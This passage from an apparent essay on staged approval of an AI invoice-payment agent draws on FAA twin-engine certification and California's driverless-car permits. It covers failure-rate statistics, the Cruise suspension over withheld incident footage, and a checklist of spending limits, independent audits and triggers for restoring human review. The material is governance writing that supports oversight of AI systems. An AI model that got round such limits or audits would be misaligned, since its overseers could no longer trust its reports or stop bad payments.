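The FAA also made an exception to its demand for flying experience. In May 1994 it set special conditions under which the Boeing 777 could receive 180-minute approval along with its basic certification, with extra testing before the aircraft entered service replacing the usual service record. This is the closest aviation precedent for replaying old invoices through a new version of an agent, but engineers understand how engines wear out much better than anyone understands how an AI model will respond to an unfamiliar document.

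Aviation treated software differently from engines. The industry's certification standard, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, set no numerical requirement for software because methods of estimating the probability of errors were not considered trustworthy enough. Developers were told to follow good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought good practice was valuable but fell far short of the assurance that aircraft needed. The successful regulation of engines is therefore weak evidence that companies can certify agents in the same way.

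### Driverless cars in California

Developers of driverless cars face the same statistical problem. Americans die on the road at a rate of about 1 per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that test driving alone cannot prove safety before the cars go on sale.

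The safety engineer Bishop (2016) proposed a way around this problem in his reply, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* He would count crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags would protect passengers whoever was driving. By his reading of the same calculations, a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. A company could likewise count wrong payments of every size instead of waiting for a ruinous one. But an agent that makes no typing mistakes may still be easy to defraud, so this works only if the agent's small errors are related to its large ones in a known way.

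*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes another objection. Nobody puts a car on the road without good reason to think it safe, so the useful question is how much the miles driven without incident add to that earlier confidence. Strong claims are still hard to prove this way, according to the post.

California deals with the shortage of evidence by granting authority in stages. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (28 April 2026) describes the rules. A manufacturer first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to operate commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that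 the vehicle is safe.

These distances prove very little by themselves. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the car crashes less often than about once every 17,000 miles, while human drivers injure someone about once every 1.3 million miles. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that California is the only state to require a set number of test miles, and that research suggests far more would be necessary. The requirement can filter out cars with frequent faults, but most of the assurance has to come from the safety case and from what happens after deployment.

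The state can also take authority back. On 2 October 2023, a vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then moved about 20 feet with her underneath as it tried to pull over. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), Cruise showed officials a video that ended at the first stop and did not tell them about the later movement. The department learned of it from another agency.

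On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for commercial operation and driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the suspension had no set length and would last until Cruise met the department's requirements. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it returned to an earlier stage rather than stopping entirely. The department based its decision on one incident that revealed a dangerous behaviour and on Cruise's failure to disclose it, not on a crash rate. That failure gave the department less reason to trust Cruise's other evidence. The 2026 rules add milder options, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather.

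| | Twin-engine flights | Driverless cars in California | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to count | Engine shutdowns | Crashes, system failures, hard braking | Wrong payments, if someone finds them |
| Who judges the evidence | FAA | Department of Motor Vehicles | Usually the company using the agent |
| Evidence pooled across users | Yes, worldwide | Across a manufacturer's fleet | Rarely |
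| Pace of change | An engine type can stay in service for decades | Software changes during service | The model may change monthly |

The last row shows the most serious problem for agents. An engine's record from five years ago is still relevant to the same type of engine today, but a company's evidence about its agent may be out of date before the company finishes collecting it. The first row also matters, because a wrong payment can look exactly like a correct one, while an engine shutdown is hard to overlook.

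### A checklist for each action class

A company can use the staged approach from both precedents if it sets conditions for each action class separately. The example below covers medium bills ($500 to $10,000) when the supplier is known and the documents match. Next-day release halves the average loss from a bad payment to $1,500, so the company needs to show a failure rate below 1 in 375.

| Condition | What the company could require for medium bills |
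|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | 1,125 audited payments with no failures, about six months' worth |
| Bounded loss | A $50,000 daily limit that the agent cannot change |
| Tested rollback | Staff cancel a scheduled payment each month and time how long it takes |
| Independent checking | Auditors use bank records and suppliers' statements, not the agent's reports |
| Named owner | The finance manager, who can restore the gate without asking anyone |
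| Renewed testing after changes | A replay of archived invoices, then approvals until a fresh sample passes |
| Trigger for restoring the gate | Two confirmed bad payments in the latest 1,000, or any payment over a limit |

The rate condition should count only failures that get past the automated checks, because the clerk would have had a chance to stop those. To move faster, the company can replay archived payments through the current version and audit the results, provided those payments resemble the bills it pays now. The amount of retesting can depend on the size of the change. A new model should go through the whole test, while a change to the wording of payment notices might need only a few checks.

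It helps to calculate in advance how often the trigger would be wrong. If the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 5,000, the chance of two or more failures in a given 1,000 payments is under 2%, so the gate would rarely come back because of bad luck. If the rate rises to 1 in 200, the chance is about 96%. At 200 medium bills a month, though, the second failure would take about two months to appear on average, and auditors who check only a sample would need longer to find it. Because of this delay, the gate also comes back after a single payment over a limit, which should never happen.

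Restoring the gate should be much easier than removing it. In the earlier example, four departments had to agree before the agent could pay small bills alone. If the same four had to agree to reverse that decision, bad payments could continue for weeks. The owner also needs clerks who still know how to review these bills. If the company has moved them all to other work, the software can hold the payments, but nobody will be ready to review them.
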